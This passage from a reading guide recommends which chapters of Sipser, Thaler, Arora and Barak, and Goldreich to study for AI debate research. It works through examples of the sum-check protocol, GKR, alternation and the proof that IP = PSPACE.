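Sipser's example is deciding whether a formula is as short as possible. The alternating machine first splits over all shorter formulas, and each one must differ from the original. For each, it then splits over settings of the variables, and needs only one where the two formulas disagree. In a debate, Alice might claim that "x or y" is as short as possible. Bob offers "x" as a replacement. Alice answers with x = 0 and y = 1, which makes the original true and the replacement false, and the judge can confirm this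 immediately. The same section defines the levels of the polynomial hierarchy by how many times a machine may switch between the two kinds of split. These levels are the middle rows of the table in which Irving and colleagues match debate lengths to complexity classes.

The section's main theorem relates time on an alternating machine to memory on an ordinary one. An ordinary machine can simulate f steps of an alternating machine using memory proportional to f, and an alternating machine can simulate a computation that uses memory f in time proportional to f². Alternating polynomial time therefore equals PSPACE, and this equality includes the converse that Irving and colleagues leave unproved.

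The theorem also gives a rough estimate of a debate's length. A computation with 1,000 bits of memory passes through at most about 2^1,000 configurations, so a debate by halving takes about 1,000 rounds. In each round Alice states a configuration of about 1,000 bits, for a total of about a million bits. That is small compared with 2^1,000 steps, but a human judge could not read it all.

### What to read and what to skip

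The section numbers below are from the third edition of *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, the one Irving and colleagues cite. The first two editions number the sections of chapters 9 and 10 the same way. The third mainly adds a section on deterministic context-free languages, which debate papers don't use, so a second-hand copy of the second edition would do. The first edition is less suitable for independent study because it has no sample solutions.

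| Section | Subject | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and the part of 3.2 on nondeterminism | Turing machines | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' records of a computation |
| 5.3 | Translating one problem into another | Every completeness proof |
| 7.1–7.4 | P, NP and the Cook–Levin theorem | The shortest debates in Irving and colleagues' table |
| 8.1–8.3 | PSPACE, TQBF and games | Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1 |
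| 9.2 | Oracles and relativisation | Brown-Cohen and colleagues; *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
| 9.3 | Circuit complexity | The limit on Bob's computation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
| 10.2 | Randomised algorithms | Preparation for 10.4 |
| 10.3 | Alternation and the polynomial hierarchy | All of Irving and colleagues' table |
| 10.4 | Interactive proofs | Hammond and Adam-Day; background to the other papers |

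These sections come to about 80 pages, not counting 9.3, 10.2 and 10.4. Sections 10.2 and 10.4 add about 25 more. Readers who are new to proofs should also read Chapter 0, which covers sets, graphs, logic and the common types of proof.

A reader preparing for debate research can skip Part One, about 130 pages on automata and grammars, except for Section 1.2, where Sipser introduces nondeterminism with machines much simpler than Turing machines. Most of Part Two, on computability, concerns problems that no algorithm can solve and isn't needed either. The later material on logarithmic memory, approximation algorithms, parallel computation and cryptography can also wait.

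Section 9.2 is only a few pages long, but it is worth reading carefully because debate papers use oracles so heavily. Sipser describes one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, which shows that a proof technique that works equally well with any oracle cannot settle whether P equals NP. For the second oracle, he asks whether it answers "yes" to any string of a given length. If the length is 100 bits, an algorithm without help may have to try 2^100 strings, but someone who knows the right string can name it and the algorithm can check it with one query. A judge who consults human judgement as an oracle can benefit from a debater in the same way.

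Section 10.4 goes from the graph non-isomorphism protocol to a full proof that IP = PSPACE in about twelve pages. The proof depends on a technique from the end of Section 10.2, where Sipser tests whether two decision diagrams are equivalent by giving their true/false variables values other than 0 and 1. The easier direction of the proof also shows how an interactive proof differs from a debate. Sipser calculates the prover's best chance of success by working backwards through the conversation. He takes the maximum over possible messages on the prover's turns and the average over coin tosses on the verifier's. In a debate, he would take the minimum on Bob's turns, because Bob picks the message that is worst for Alice.

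### The exercises

The exercises in Chapter 8 give readers practice in describing complete winning strategies, showing that an algorithm can reuse memory, and translating one game into another. In an early one, readers start from a position in noughts and crosses and must describe a winning strategy, including a response to every move the opponent could make. In another, they must prove that deciding who can win at go-moku, a five-in-a-row game, is in PSPACE when the board can be any size.

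The cat-and-mouse problem is especially useful for thinking about debate because it shows that a long debate, or one with many possible lines of argument, doesn't necessarily decide harder questions. A cat and a mouse take turns moving between neighbouring points of a graph. The cat wins if it catches the mouse, and the mouse wins if it reaches a hole first. The number of possible games is exponential, but Sipser asks the reader to show that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the cat can win. On a graph of 100 points, a position consists of where the cat is, where the mouse is and whose turn it is, so there are at most 20,000 positions to consider. In generalised geography, a position also includes which points the players have already used, so the number of positions can grow exponentially.

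People studying alone will have trouble checking their work on these problems, because the book has solutions to only three of the Chapter 8 exercises, all about logarithmic memory.

### Where the book falls short

Sipser has no section on proofs with several provers, on efficient provers or on PCPs, so the reader won't learn why cross-examination raises the power of debate to NEXP, or how to design a protocol in which the honest side does only reasonable work. Sipser places no limit on the prover's computing power, an assumption that debate researchers have tried to remove since 2020. The book was also published too early to cover outcome indistinguishability, one of the ideas behind prover-estimator debate.

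Another limitation is that these theorems concern how difficulty grows with problem size. Sipser points out that ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so in principle a machine could store the best move for each in a table, although the table would not fit in our galaxy. Results about PSPACE apply only to versions of chess that allow boards of any size. Similarly, Theorem 1 describes what happens as questions and debates get longer, and doesn't show how hard a particular ten-minute debate is to judge.

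For readers who prefer lectures, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Computation* (2020) has videos of Sipser teaching, along with problem sets and exams. In the course's *Lecture Notes* (2020), lectures 17 to 19 cover PSPACE and games, lecture 22 introduces oracles, and the last two cover interactive proofs. The syllabus omits alternation and stops before the full proof that IP = PSPACE, so a debate reader who follows the videos should read Section 10.3 of the textbook separately.

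Moore and Mertens's *The Nature of Computation* could supplement Sipser but not replace him, since the page for a graduate complexity course at MIT in spring 2026 calls it "awesome for the intuition (but short on the proofs)". The same page notes that Sipser covers some of the topics in the first few lectures, and that the course then relies mainly on Arora and Barak. *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* also treats Sipser as secondary to Arora and Barak, because he covers only the core material. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to learn complexity theory at graduate level. But the 2018 debate paper uses the core material, so someone who mainly wants to follow that paper can start with Sipser's chapter on memory and his section on alternation.

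## Starting with protocols: Thaler's book

Readers who want to see protocols at work before studying complexity classes can start with Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2022). The book is about verifiable computing, in which a party that runs a computation for someone else proves that the answer is right. In one of Thaler's examples, a business stores its data with a cloud provider, asks it to run a program on the data, and wants to check the output without repeating the computation.

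Thaler wants a proof system to be complete and sound, with proofs that are quick to check and quick to find. Sipser's account omits the last requirement and gives the prover unlimited computing power. Thaler treats the running times of the prover and the verifier as the two most important measures of a protocol's efficiency, and he works them out for each of his main protocols.

Thaler assumes little background: modular arithmetic, some facts about finite fields and groups, and basic probability. Knowing about P, NP and NP-completeness helps but isn't required. But he warns that readers need "significant mathematical maturity" and must be comfortable with theorems and proofs. Many machine learning researchers will know enough probability and algebra but have had less practice with proofs.

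### Checking a matrix product

Thaler's book and his Georgetown University course, *COSC 544*, both introduce randomness before interaction. The book's first proof system is Freivalds' 1977 method for checking a matrix product, which Kalai also uses as her example. To check that AB = C, the verifier multiplies both sides by a random vector x and compares the results. For n-by-n matrices this takes about n² steps, while the fastest known algorithm for computing the product takes about n^2.37 and isn't practical.

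Freivalds chose every entry of x at random. Thaler instead picks one random number r and sets x = (r, r², ..., r^n), which makes it easier to see why the method works. He does all the arithmetic modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Multiplying a row of C by x then gives a polynomial in r whose coefficients are the entries of the row. Suppose a row of a 2-by-2 product should be (4, 3), but C has (4, 5). The correct polynomial is 4r + 3r², but C gives 4r + 5r². Modulo 101, these agree only when r is 0, so the other 100 choices of r reveal the error.

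Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. Thaler uses this fact throughout his early chapters. It lets two people compare files of a million characters by sending about 80 bits. One person treats her file as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a random point modulo a prime just above 10^12, and sends the point and the value. The other evaluates his file's polynomial at the same point. If the files differ, the two values match with a probability of at most one in a million.

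### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised, is the basis of most of the interactive proofs in Thaler's book. The prover claims that the values of a polynomial g over all 0/1 inputs add up to a certain number. If g has v variables, there are 2^v such inputs, too many for the verifier to try, but the verifier can evaluate g at a single point.

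Such sums arise in counting the variable settings that make a Boolean formula true. In a technique called arithmetisation, Thaler rewrites the formula as a polynomial by replacing "y and z" with yz, "not y" with 1 − y, and "y or z" with y + z − yz. At 0/1 inputs, the polynomial equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

For the formula "x1 or x2", the polynomial is g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2, with arithmetic modulo 101. It equals 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three inputs, so the sum is 3. The example is small enough to show every step, though a verifier could easily add up four values alone.

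1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the result: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1.
3. The verifier checks that the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. They do, since 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number, say 5, and sends it to the prover. At X = 5 the polynomial equals 6, so the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
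4. The prover sends g(5, X) = 5 − 4X.
5. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, and they do, since 5 + 1 = 6. It picks another random number, say 7, and works out 5 − 4 × 7 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101.
6. The verifier evaluates g(5, 7) without help. It gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, again 78, and accepts.

The random number in step 3 takes the place of the opponent in a debate. The message X + 1 contains two smaller claims, that one solution has x1 = 0 and that two have x1 = 1. In a debate like the one about counting primes, Bob would point to whichever claim was false. Without an opponent, the verifier doesn't know which claim to challenge, so it picks a random point on the line through both values. If either value is false, the line changes at nearly every other point. The method needs a g that is defined at inputs like 5, and human judgement may not provide one.

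### How the verifier catches a false claim

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send the true polynomial X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might send 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3. At the random point 5 this equals 11, but g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 6, so the prover has another false claim to defend. It might then send 8 − 5X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 3, which add up to 11. At the random point 7 this equals −27, or 74 modulo 101. The verifier finds that g(5, 7) is 78 and rejects.

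The prover can get away with the lie only if the verifier picks a point where the false polynomial meets the true one. The line 2X + 1 meets X + 1 only at 0. If the verifier had picked 0 in the first round, the prover's next claim would have been true and it could have answered honestly from then on. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance that the verifier picks such a point is at most 1/101 in each round and at most 2/101, or about 2%, over two rounds.

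For v variables and a field of size |F|, the same reasoning gives an error of at most vd/|F|, where d is the highest degree of any single variable. In the example, d is 1 because neither variable is squared. The verifier must also reject any message whose degree is too high, since a higher-degree polynomial could agree with the true one at more points. Applications often use fields with at least 2^128 elements, which makes the error less than 2^-121 for 100 variables and d = 1.

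Thaler proves this bound twice, once by induction on the number of variables and once by adding up the risk over the rounds. The second proof is easier to follow. In the February 2022 draft, the final calculation of the inductive proof also has a "not equal" sign where it should have an equals sign, which could confuse someone studying alone.

With 100 variables, the verifier goes through 100 short rounds and evaluates g once, instead of adding up 2^100 values. The prover still has to add up about that many. This protocol contains the main ideas of the proof that IP = PSPACE, but no real prover could run it on a large formula.

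### The GKR protocol

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol, now called GKR, for computations that a real prover can carry out. The computation is written as a circuit with layers of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer before. The prover starts with a claim about the outputs. The protocol turns this into a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the inputs, which the verifier knows.

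One of Thaler's circuits has the inputs 3, 2, 3 and 1. The middle layer computes 3 × 3 = 9, 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 1 = 1. The output layer computes 9 × 4 = 36 and 6 × 1 = 6. The protocol could go as follows, again modulo 101 and with some random choices filled in.

1. The prover claims that the outputs are 36 and 6. The verifier takes the straight line with these values at 0 and 1, which is 36 − 30z, and evaluates it at a random point. At z = 2 it gets −24.
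2. If the outputs are right, −24 equals −1 × (9 × 4) + 2 × (6 × 1). The verifier hasn't seen the four middle values, but this expression is a sum over pairs of middle gates, so the verifier can use sum-check on it.
3. For the last step of sum-check, the verifier needs two values of the polynomial 9 − 3x − 5y, which encodes the middle layer. (It equals 9, 4, 6 and 1 at the labels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).) If the random points are (2, 4) and (3, 2), an honest prover gives the values −17 and −10.
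4. Checking both values separately would double the number of claims at every layer. The prover therefore sends 7t − 17, which describes the polynomial along the line through the two points. It equals −17 at t = 0 and −10 at t = 1. The verifier picks a random t, say 3, and one claim remains: the middle layer's polynomial equals 4 at (5, −2).
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 to get from the middle layer to the inputs. The polynomial that encodes the inputs is 3 − y − xy, and the verifier can evaluate it alone.

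If the prover had claimed outputs of 36 and 7, the line would have given −22 in the first step. The prover would then have needed to support that value with a false claim about the middle layer and, unless it got lucky with the random point, a false claim about the inputs.

Thaler calls a protocol doubly-efficient if the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in time proportional to the length of the input. Earlier protocols fell short of this even for some problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with very little memory. The prover needed about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial. In GKR, each sum ranges over all pairs of gates in a layer, but the prover can skip nearly all the terms. They are zero because each gate takes its numbers from only one pair. The original version still took the prover a large polynomial number of steps, but later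 improvements, several by Thaler and his co-authors, reduced the prover's time to a constant multiple of the number of gates.

The verifier's work grows linearly with the number of layers but only logarithmically with the number of gates. If a circuit has 64 layers of 2^24 gates, about a billion gates in total, the prover sends roughly 11,000 numbers. The verifier also has to read the input. The saving is smaller for a deep, narrow circuit because it needs many stages. The wiring must also be regular enough for the verifier to work with a short description of it.

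Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended double efficiency to debate in 2023, but their protocols don't use these polynomials, because Bob finds the faulty step. Thaler's protocols also differ in whether they dictate how the prover computes the answer, which is relevant to debate. GKR requires the prover to work through an agreed circuit, whereas Thaler's own protocol for matrix multiplication lets the prover find the product by any method and then take about n² extra steps to prove it is correct.

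He applies the second protocol to counting triangles, sets of three points in a graph that are all joined to one another. The fastest known method for dense graphs begins by squaring the matrix that records which points are joined. For a graph of about a million points, the squared matrix has about 10^12 entries, but the prover sends only 180 numbers. An AI system may likewise reach an answer by a method nobody prescribed, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols still require an argument in steps that people could check.

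### Questioning provers separately

Thaler's chapter on multi-prover interactive proofs is useful for understanding cross-examination. In these protocols, several provers agree on a strategy and then answer the verifier separately, without learning what it has asked the others. Thaler compares them to suspects in separate interrogation rooms. The second prover corresponds to the independent copy of a debater that Bob may question, not to Bob, because the provers are allies.

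Adding a second prover stops the first from adapting its answers to earlier questions. In a simple protocol, the verifier asks the first prover all k questions, then asks the second prover one of them, picked at random. The second prover hears only one question, so its answer can't depend on any others. If even one of the first prover's answers differs from what the second would say, the verifier has at least a 1 in k chance of noticing. With 20 questions that minimum is 5%, and repeating the protocol 60 times raises it to about 95%.

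Thaler explains that, perhaps surprisingly, provers who can adapt can prove less, because this freedom helps dishonest provers break soundness. He also points out that so many repetitions add a lot of overhead in practice, and then presents a two-prover protocol that doesn't need them.

### Arguments and zero-knowledge

In cryptography, an "argument" is an interactive proof that only has to be sound against provers that run in polynomial time, a meaning that has little to do with debating. A convincing "proof" of a false claim is allowed to exist, as long as finding it would take far too much computing, for example because it would require breaking a code.

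Limiting the prover in this way helps the verifier. In debate, limiting both debaters can also hurt the honest one, who may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, the honest debater can win against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the guarantee is more like that of a proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a guarantee closer to that of an argument, because the computing power Bob needs depends on how complex Alice's strategy is. But this guarantee doesn't depend on a code being hard to break.

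A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Formally, an efficient algorithm called a simulator must be able to produce transcripts that look like real conversations, without help from the prover. In the graph non-isomorphism protocol, a verifier who follows the rules knows which graph it shuffled, so it can work out the honest prover's answer in advance. A verifier who breaks the rules could send some other graph H and learn which of the two original graphs it matches, so the protocol is zero-knowledge only for honest verifiers. Thaler counts roughly 24 versions of the definition, depending on choices such as whether the verifier must be honest.

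The three main theory papers on debate don't use zero-knowledge in their proofs. It is useful in cases like Thaler's example, where someone wants to prove that she knows a password without revealing it. Debaters usually have no reason to hide their evidence from the judge.

### Which chapters to read

The table uses the chapter numbers of the 2022 print edition.

| Chapters | Subject | Use for debate |
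|---|---|---|
| 2 | Comparing files; Freivalds' check | Read |
| 3 | Definitions of proofs and arguments; facts about polynomials | Read |
| 4 | Interactive proofs | Read 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, and the triangle example in 4.5 |
| 5 | Removing the interaction from a protocol | Skip |
| 6 | Turning programs into circuits | Skip |
| 7 | A first short argument built from interactive proofs | Skip |
| 8 | Multi-prover interactive proofs | Read 8.1 and 8.5 |
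| 9 | PCPs | Read 9.1 for the definition |
| 10 | Hybrids of interactive proofs and PCPs | Skip |
| 11 | Zero-knowledge | 11.1 is optional |
| 12–13 | Techniques for making protocols zero-knowledge | Skip |
| 14–16 | Polynomial commitments | Skip |
| 17–19 | SNARKs | Skip |

The recommended sections come to fewer than 100 of the book's roughly 510 pages. Most of the rest is for people who build cryptographic systems. It covers SNARKs, which are single short messages that convince a verifier both that a claim is true and that the prover knows a solution behind it. Many SNARKs use a polynomial commitment, which makes the prover fix a polynomial at the start and lets them later reveal individual values but not change them. Some commitments rely on pairings, an operation on certain algebraic groups. Because of these topics, ZK Hack's *Thaler Study Group*, which met weekly to go through the manuscript,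 was mainly for cryptographic engineers.

Some chapter numbers differ between versions of the book, so readers should check which one they have. The February 2022 draft has 16 chapters instead of 19, with multi-prover proofs in Chapter 7 and zero-knowledge in Chapter 10. Chapters 2 to 4 have the same numbers in both. Thaler offers the manuscript free on his website and reports that its technical content has been stable since mid-April 2022. One reader's notes, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero Knowledge*, follow a version dated 18 July 2023, so the free manuscript may contain corrections made after the print edition.

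Thaler advises newcomers not to skip Chapters 2 and 3. He suggests they then look at Chapter 19 for an overview of SNARKs. After that, he suggests carefully reading Section 4.1 and either the GKR section or Section 8.2, which covers a two-prover protocol for circuits. He considers Sections 4.2 to 4.5 and Chapters 5 and 6 optional on a first reading. This order suits someone who wants to design SNARKs. A debate reader can skip Chapter 19 but should read Section 4.2, which shows how sum-check applies to Boolean formulas.

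Thaler also recommends two videos of about an hour each that cover much of Chapters 2 to 4. A third video, on SNARKs, is less useful for debate.

In one Chapter 3 exercise, readers write a short Python program to extend a table of values to a polynomial like the ones in GKR. In another, they start with the values 3, 4, 1 and 2 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and find the polynomial modulo 11 and its value at (2, 4). Anyone working alone can check their answer against the polynomial 3 − 2x + y and its value there, 3.

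### What is missing for debate

Thaler explains complexity classes only as far as his protocols require. He defines NP and IP and briefly describes MA and PSPACE, but has no section on the polynomial hierarchy or alternation. Someone who has read only his book would be well prepared for double efficiency, but would struggle with the table in which Irving and colleagues match debate lengths to complexity classes.

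The book also has no section on relativisation. Thaler uses oracles for other purposes. In sum-check, an oracle gives the verifier the value of g at a random point, and in the chapter on removing interaction, a "random oracle" stands in for a cryptographic function. A reader won't learn from either use which theorems still hold when an oracle represents human judgement, as it does in debate papers.

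Thaler's book also leaves out games between opposing provers. Its provers work alone or together, so readers won't learn how to describe a winning strategy against an opponent or how an equilibrium works. They can learn to describe winning strategies from Sipser's formula game.

His treatment of IP = PSPACE has gaps as well. For one direction, he derives a protocol from repeated matrix multiplication but leaves out how the verifier evaluates the polynomial that describes the machine's steps. For the other, he refers readers elsewhere for the proof that the prover's best strategy can be found using a small amount of memory. He also recommends Arora and Barak's graduate textbook for how to translate problems solvable with limited memory into TQBF.

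## Using a graduate text as the main source: Arora and Barak, and Goldreich

Thaler's readers need a second book for complexity classes, and Sipser's need one for proofs with several provers. A graduate text on complexity theory can serve both groups. The two standard choices are Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach* (2009) and Goldreich's *Computational Complexity: A Conceptual Perspective* (2008). Most readers working on debate will do better with Arora and Barak as their main source and Goldreich's shorter surveys for the definitions.

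### The case for each book

In the preface to *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak say they assume "essentially no computational background and very minimal mathematical background", and they review the mathematics in an appendix. They wrote for physicists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, and chose simple definitions and proofs over the most general ones. Readers who have covered Chapters 1, 2 and 7 can read almost any other chapter on its own, which suits someone who wants to learn interactive proofs but not, say, quantum computing. Bun assigns the book at Boston University, and the graduate course at MIT relies mainly on it.

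Goldreich expects readers to be fairly comfortable with algorithms. According to *Computational complexity* (2008), a summary of his book in *SIGACT News*, he starts each topic with the intuitive questions behind it, then explains why researchers chose their definitions. He regards these "non-technical" aspects as the core of the field. In *Algorithms and Complexity II*, Antonopoulos (2013) lists both books as texts for a course in Athens.

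Daniel Apon, who had taught himself complexity theory from Arora and Barak, reviewed both books together in *The Book Review Column* (Gasarch, 2010). He considers both suitable for self-study by anyone with reasonable mathematical maturity. He describes Goldreich's book as progressing step by step from start to finish, and Arora and Barak's as wider in range, with chapters that depend less on one another. *Computational Complexity* (2010), a review of Goldreich's book in *Software Engineering Notes*, is less encouraging for beginners, concluding that the book's analytical rigour puts it outside the interests of typical undergraduates.

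### Which chapters of Arora and Barak to read

The section numbers below come from the contents list in the complete draft. Earlier drafts number some sections differently.

| Sections | Subject | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.6, 2.1–2.3 | Turing machines, P, NP | Everything that follows |
| 3.4 | Oracles and relativisation | Brown-Cohen and colleagues; *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
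| 4.1–4.2 | Memory, TQBF and games | Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1 |
| 5.1–5.3 | The polynomial hierarchy and alternation | Irving and colleagues' table of debate lengths |
| 6.1 | Circuits | The limit on Bob's computation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
| 7.1–7.4 | Randomised algorithms | Preparation for Chapter 8 |
| 8.1–8.5 | Interactive proofs, including several provers | Hammond and Adam-Day; the NEXP claim in Barnes and colleagues |
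| 9.2–9.4 | Pseudorandomness and zero-knowledge | Optional background to outcome indistinguishability |
| 11.1–11.3 | PCPs | Background to Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
| 12.5 | Sensitivity of Boolean functions | Stable arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
| 17.1–17.2 | Counting problems | The debate about counting primes |
| A.2 | Probability, including bounds on large deviations | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for varying answers |

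Sections 4.1–4.2 and 5.1–5.3 cover nearly everything that Irving and colleagues' paper uses in about 13 pages. Sipser covers the same material more slowly and with more examples, so a reader who finds Section 4.2 too terse can read his account of TQBF and then return.

Section 12.5 introduces block sensitivity, which neither Sipser nor Thaler covers. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate is a fractional version of this quantity. The section is easy to overlook because it is in a chapter on decision trees, which looks irrelevant to debate.

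### Proving that IP = PSPACE

The Coke and Pepsi example comes from the draft chapter *Interactive proofs*, which is Chapter 8 of Arora and Barak's book. The chapter's main theorem is IP = PSPACE. Both Arora and Barak's book and Goldreich's prove the harder direction by constructing an interactive proof for TQBF.

Arora and Barak (2007), in a draft of *Computational Complexity*, turn the formula into a polynomial by arithmetisation, as Thaler does. They then replace each "there is" quantifier with a sum over the values 0 and 1, and each "for all" with a product over the same values. None of the numbers is negative, so a sum is positive when at least one term is, and a product is positive only when both factors are. The whole expression is therefore positive exactly when the formula is true.

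The formula "there is x such that for all y: (x or y) and (x or not y)" is true, because x = 1 satisfies both brackets. Its polynomial is p(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + xy). This equals x both when y is 0 and when y is 1, so the product over y is x². Adding the values of x² at 0 and 1 gives 1, which is positive.

Here the "for all" multiplied two polynomials of degree 1 and produced one of degree 2. Each further "for all" can double the degree again. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, gives an example with one "there is" followed by n "for all" quantifiers, in which the bracket is x + yₙ. The innermost quantifier produces x(1 + x), and each of the others squares what it receives. With 30 such quantifiers the degree is about a billion. In the sum-check protocol the prover has to send these polynomials to the verifier, so one message would contain hundreds of millions of coefficients.

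The remedy works because x² equals x when x is 0 or 1. The quantifiers use only those two values, so the parties can replace any polynomial q(x) with the linear polynomial x·q(1) + (1 − x)·q(0), which has the same values at 0 and 1. In the example, this replaces x² with x.

The verifier has to check this replacement because x² and x differ at the random points it uses, so each replacement needs its own round. Here is the protocol with arithmetic modulo 101 and some random choices filled in.

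1. The prover claims that the whole expression equals 1.
2. The prover sends the lowered polynomial, X. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, and picks the random point 5. The prover must now show that the lowered polynomial really equals 5 there.
3. The prover sends the polynomial as it was before lowering, X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, and the verifier checks that the line through them equals 5 at the point 5. It does, since 5 × 1 + (1 − 5) × 0 = 5. The verifier then picks a fresh random value for x, say 8. Since X² is 64 at that point, the prover must show that p(8, 0) × p(8, 1) = 64.
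4. The prover sends p(8, Y) = 8 + 49Y − 49Y². The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are both 8, multiply to 64. It picks y = 3 and gets −286, which is 17 modulo 101.
5. The verifier works out p(8, 3) from the formula. It gets (8 + 3 − 24)(1 − 3 + 24) = −13 × 22 = −286, and accepts.

The extra round doesn't help a prover that lies. If the second bracket is changed to "(not x or not y)", the formula requires x and y to differ. It is now false, because y can equal x whatever x is. The product over y is x − x², which is 0 at both 0 and 1, so the true lowered polynomial is 0 everywhere. The prover can still claim a total of 1 and send X and then X², as before, and both messages will pass the verifier's checks. But X² equals the true polynomial, X − X², at only two of the 101 possible points, 0 and 51. At the point 8, the prover enters the next round having to defend the value 64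 when the true value is −56.

Arora and Barak lower the degree of every free variable after each quantifier. This adds roughly 5,000 rounds for a formula with 100 variables.

The products can also make the numbers enormous. In Goldreich's example with 30 "for all" quantifiers, the final value has more than 160 million digits. Arora and Barak let the prover choose a prime that doesn't divide the value, and both parties calculate modulo that prime. A cheating prover gains nothing from this choice, because a false formula has value 0, which is 0 modulo every prime.

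Arora and Barak's proof is the better one for a first reading. Goldreich avoids high degrees by restricting attention to formulas in which no variable appears on both sides of more than one "for all". He states that any formula can be rewritten in this form, but in his short account he leaves the rewriting to the reader. Arora and Barak show how to do it by introducing fresh copies of the earlier variables after each "for all" and requiring them to equal the originals. They then offer an alternative, the straight-line method, which Sipser's textbook proof also uses. Goldreich also says he will give a protocol for false quantified formulas and then describes one for true formulas, which may puzzle someone studying alone.

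Goldreich's sketch is clearer on the other direction, that every problem in IP is in PSPACE. Like Sipser, he shows how to find the prover's best strategy using little memory, the step Thaler leaves out.

The theorem means that a judge who tosses coins and questions one prover can decide the same problems as a judge who listens to two debaters. But the judge with one prover has to evaluate the formula at points such as x = 8, and the theorem fails when human judgement is used as an oracle.

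### What Goldreich's definitions teach

Goldreich is most useful for explaining why the definitions are as they are. His *Probabilistic Proof Systems: A Primer* is a shortened, self-contained version of the 67-page Chapter 9 of his book. On his *Probabilistic Proof Systems* web page, he recommends the primer over his other surveys of the subject and also lists a 2024/25 account for a general audience.

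Before defining anything, Goldreich considers what people accept as proof outside mathematics. His examples include a witness who withstands cross-examination by an opponent, and debates in politics and science. He also notes that some proofs by contradiction imitate an argument with an imaginary sceptic.

#### Randomness

Interaction adds nothing to NP if the verifier is deterministic, and Goldreich draws the general moral that there is no point in interacting with someone whose moves are easy to predict.

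Debate reaches PSPACE even though the judge in Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1 tosses no coins. In an interactive proof without randomness, the prover can fill in the verifier's lines correctly, because anyone can compute them. In a debate, if Alice filled in Bob's lines, she would choose weak objections, and the judge couldn't check whether they were the strongest ones. Bob's freedom to choose his own objections therefore serves the same purpose as the coin tosses in an interactive proof.

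#### Public and private coins

In the graph non-isomorphism protocol, the verifier hides its coin toss from the prover. Goldreich calls a system "public-coin" if the verifier's messages reveal every toss, and sums up Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem as showing that random questions are as powerful as clever ones. Arora and Barak show how this works for graphs by turning the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic into a claim about the size of a set.

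We can form a set by pairing every labelled graph isomorphic to either of the two originals with each shuffle of its labels that leaves it unchanged. A star on four vertices has 4 labelled versions, each unchanged by 6 shuffles, which makes 24 pairs. A path on four vertices has 12 versions, each unchanged by 2 shuffles, which also makes 24. The set therefore has 48 members if the originals are a star and a path, but only 24 if both are paths, because they share the same versions. For graphs with n vertices, the set has 2 × n! members if the originals are not isomorphic and n! if they are.

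The prover now has to convince the verifier that the set is the larger size.

1. The verifier picks a random hash function, which gives each pair a number from 1 to 128, and a random target number. It announces both.
2. The prover looks for a pair in the set that hashes to the target, and sends it with a relabelling that proves it belongs to the set.
3. The verifier checks the relabelling and the hash.

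With 24 pairs, at most 24 of the 128 targets have a match, so the prover succeeds at most 19% of the time. With 48 pairs, Arora and Barak's calculation gives a success rate of at least 30%. After enough repetitions, the verifier can tell the two cases apart, even though it has kept nothing secret.

With one prover, then, secret coins are only a convenience. With several provers some secrecy is essential, as it is in cross-examination.

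#### The number of messages

Goldreich also explains that any interactive proof with a number of messages fixed in advance, whether ten or a thousand, can be converted into one with two messages, though the verifier has to do more work for each. If two messages were enough to prove that a Boolean formula has no solution, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most theorists consider unlikely.

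In debate, by contrast, each extra statement in Irving and colleagues' table leads to a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy, and theorists believe that these levels all differ. Arora and Barak describe public-coin proofs as resembling alternating quantifiers, but with "for most" in place of "for all", which helps explain the difference. An opponent in a debate can expose a false claim even if only one reply would do so, whereas a random question is likely to expose it only if many questions would.

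#### The power of the honest prover

The standard definition puts no limit on the prover. Goldreich separates two consequences of this. Soundness becomes stronger, because the verifier is safe against every possible liar. Completeness becomes weaker, because the honest prover may need more computing power than anyone has. He then describes three ways to require a reasonably efficient honest prover:

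- It runs in polynomial time if someone gives it a written proof, such as a setting that satisfies a formula.
- It runs in polynomial time with an oracle for the problem in question, like the prover in the graph protocol.
- Its running time is polynomial in the time needed to solve the problem unaided. If solving takes 2^n steps, the prover may take 2^(3n) but not 2^(n²).

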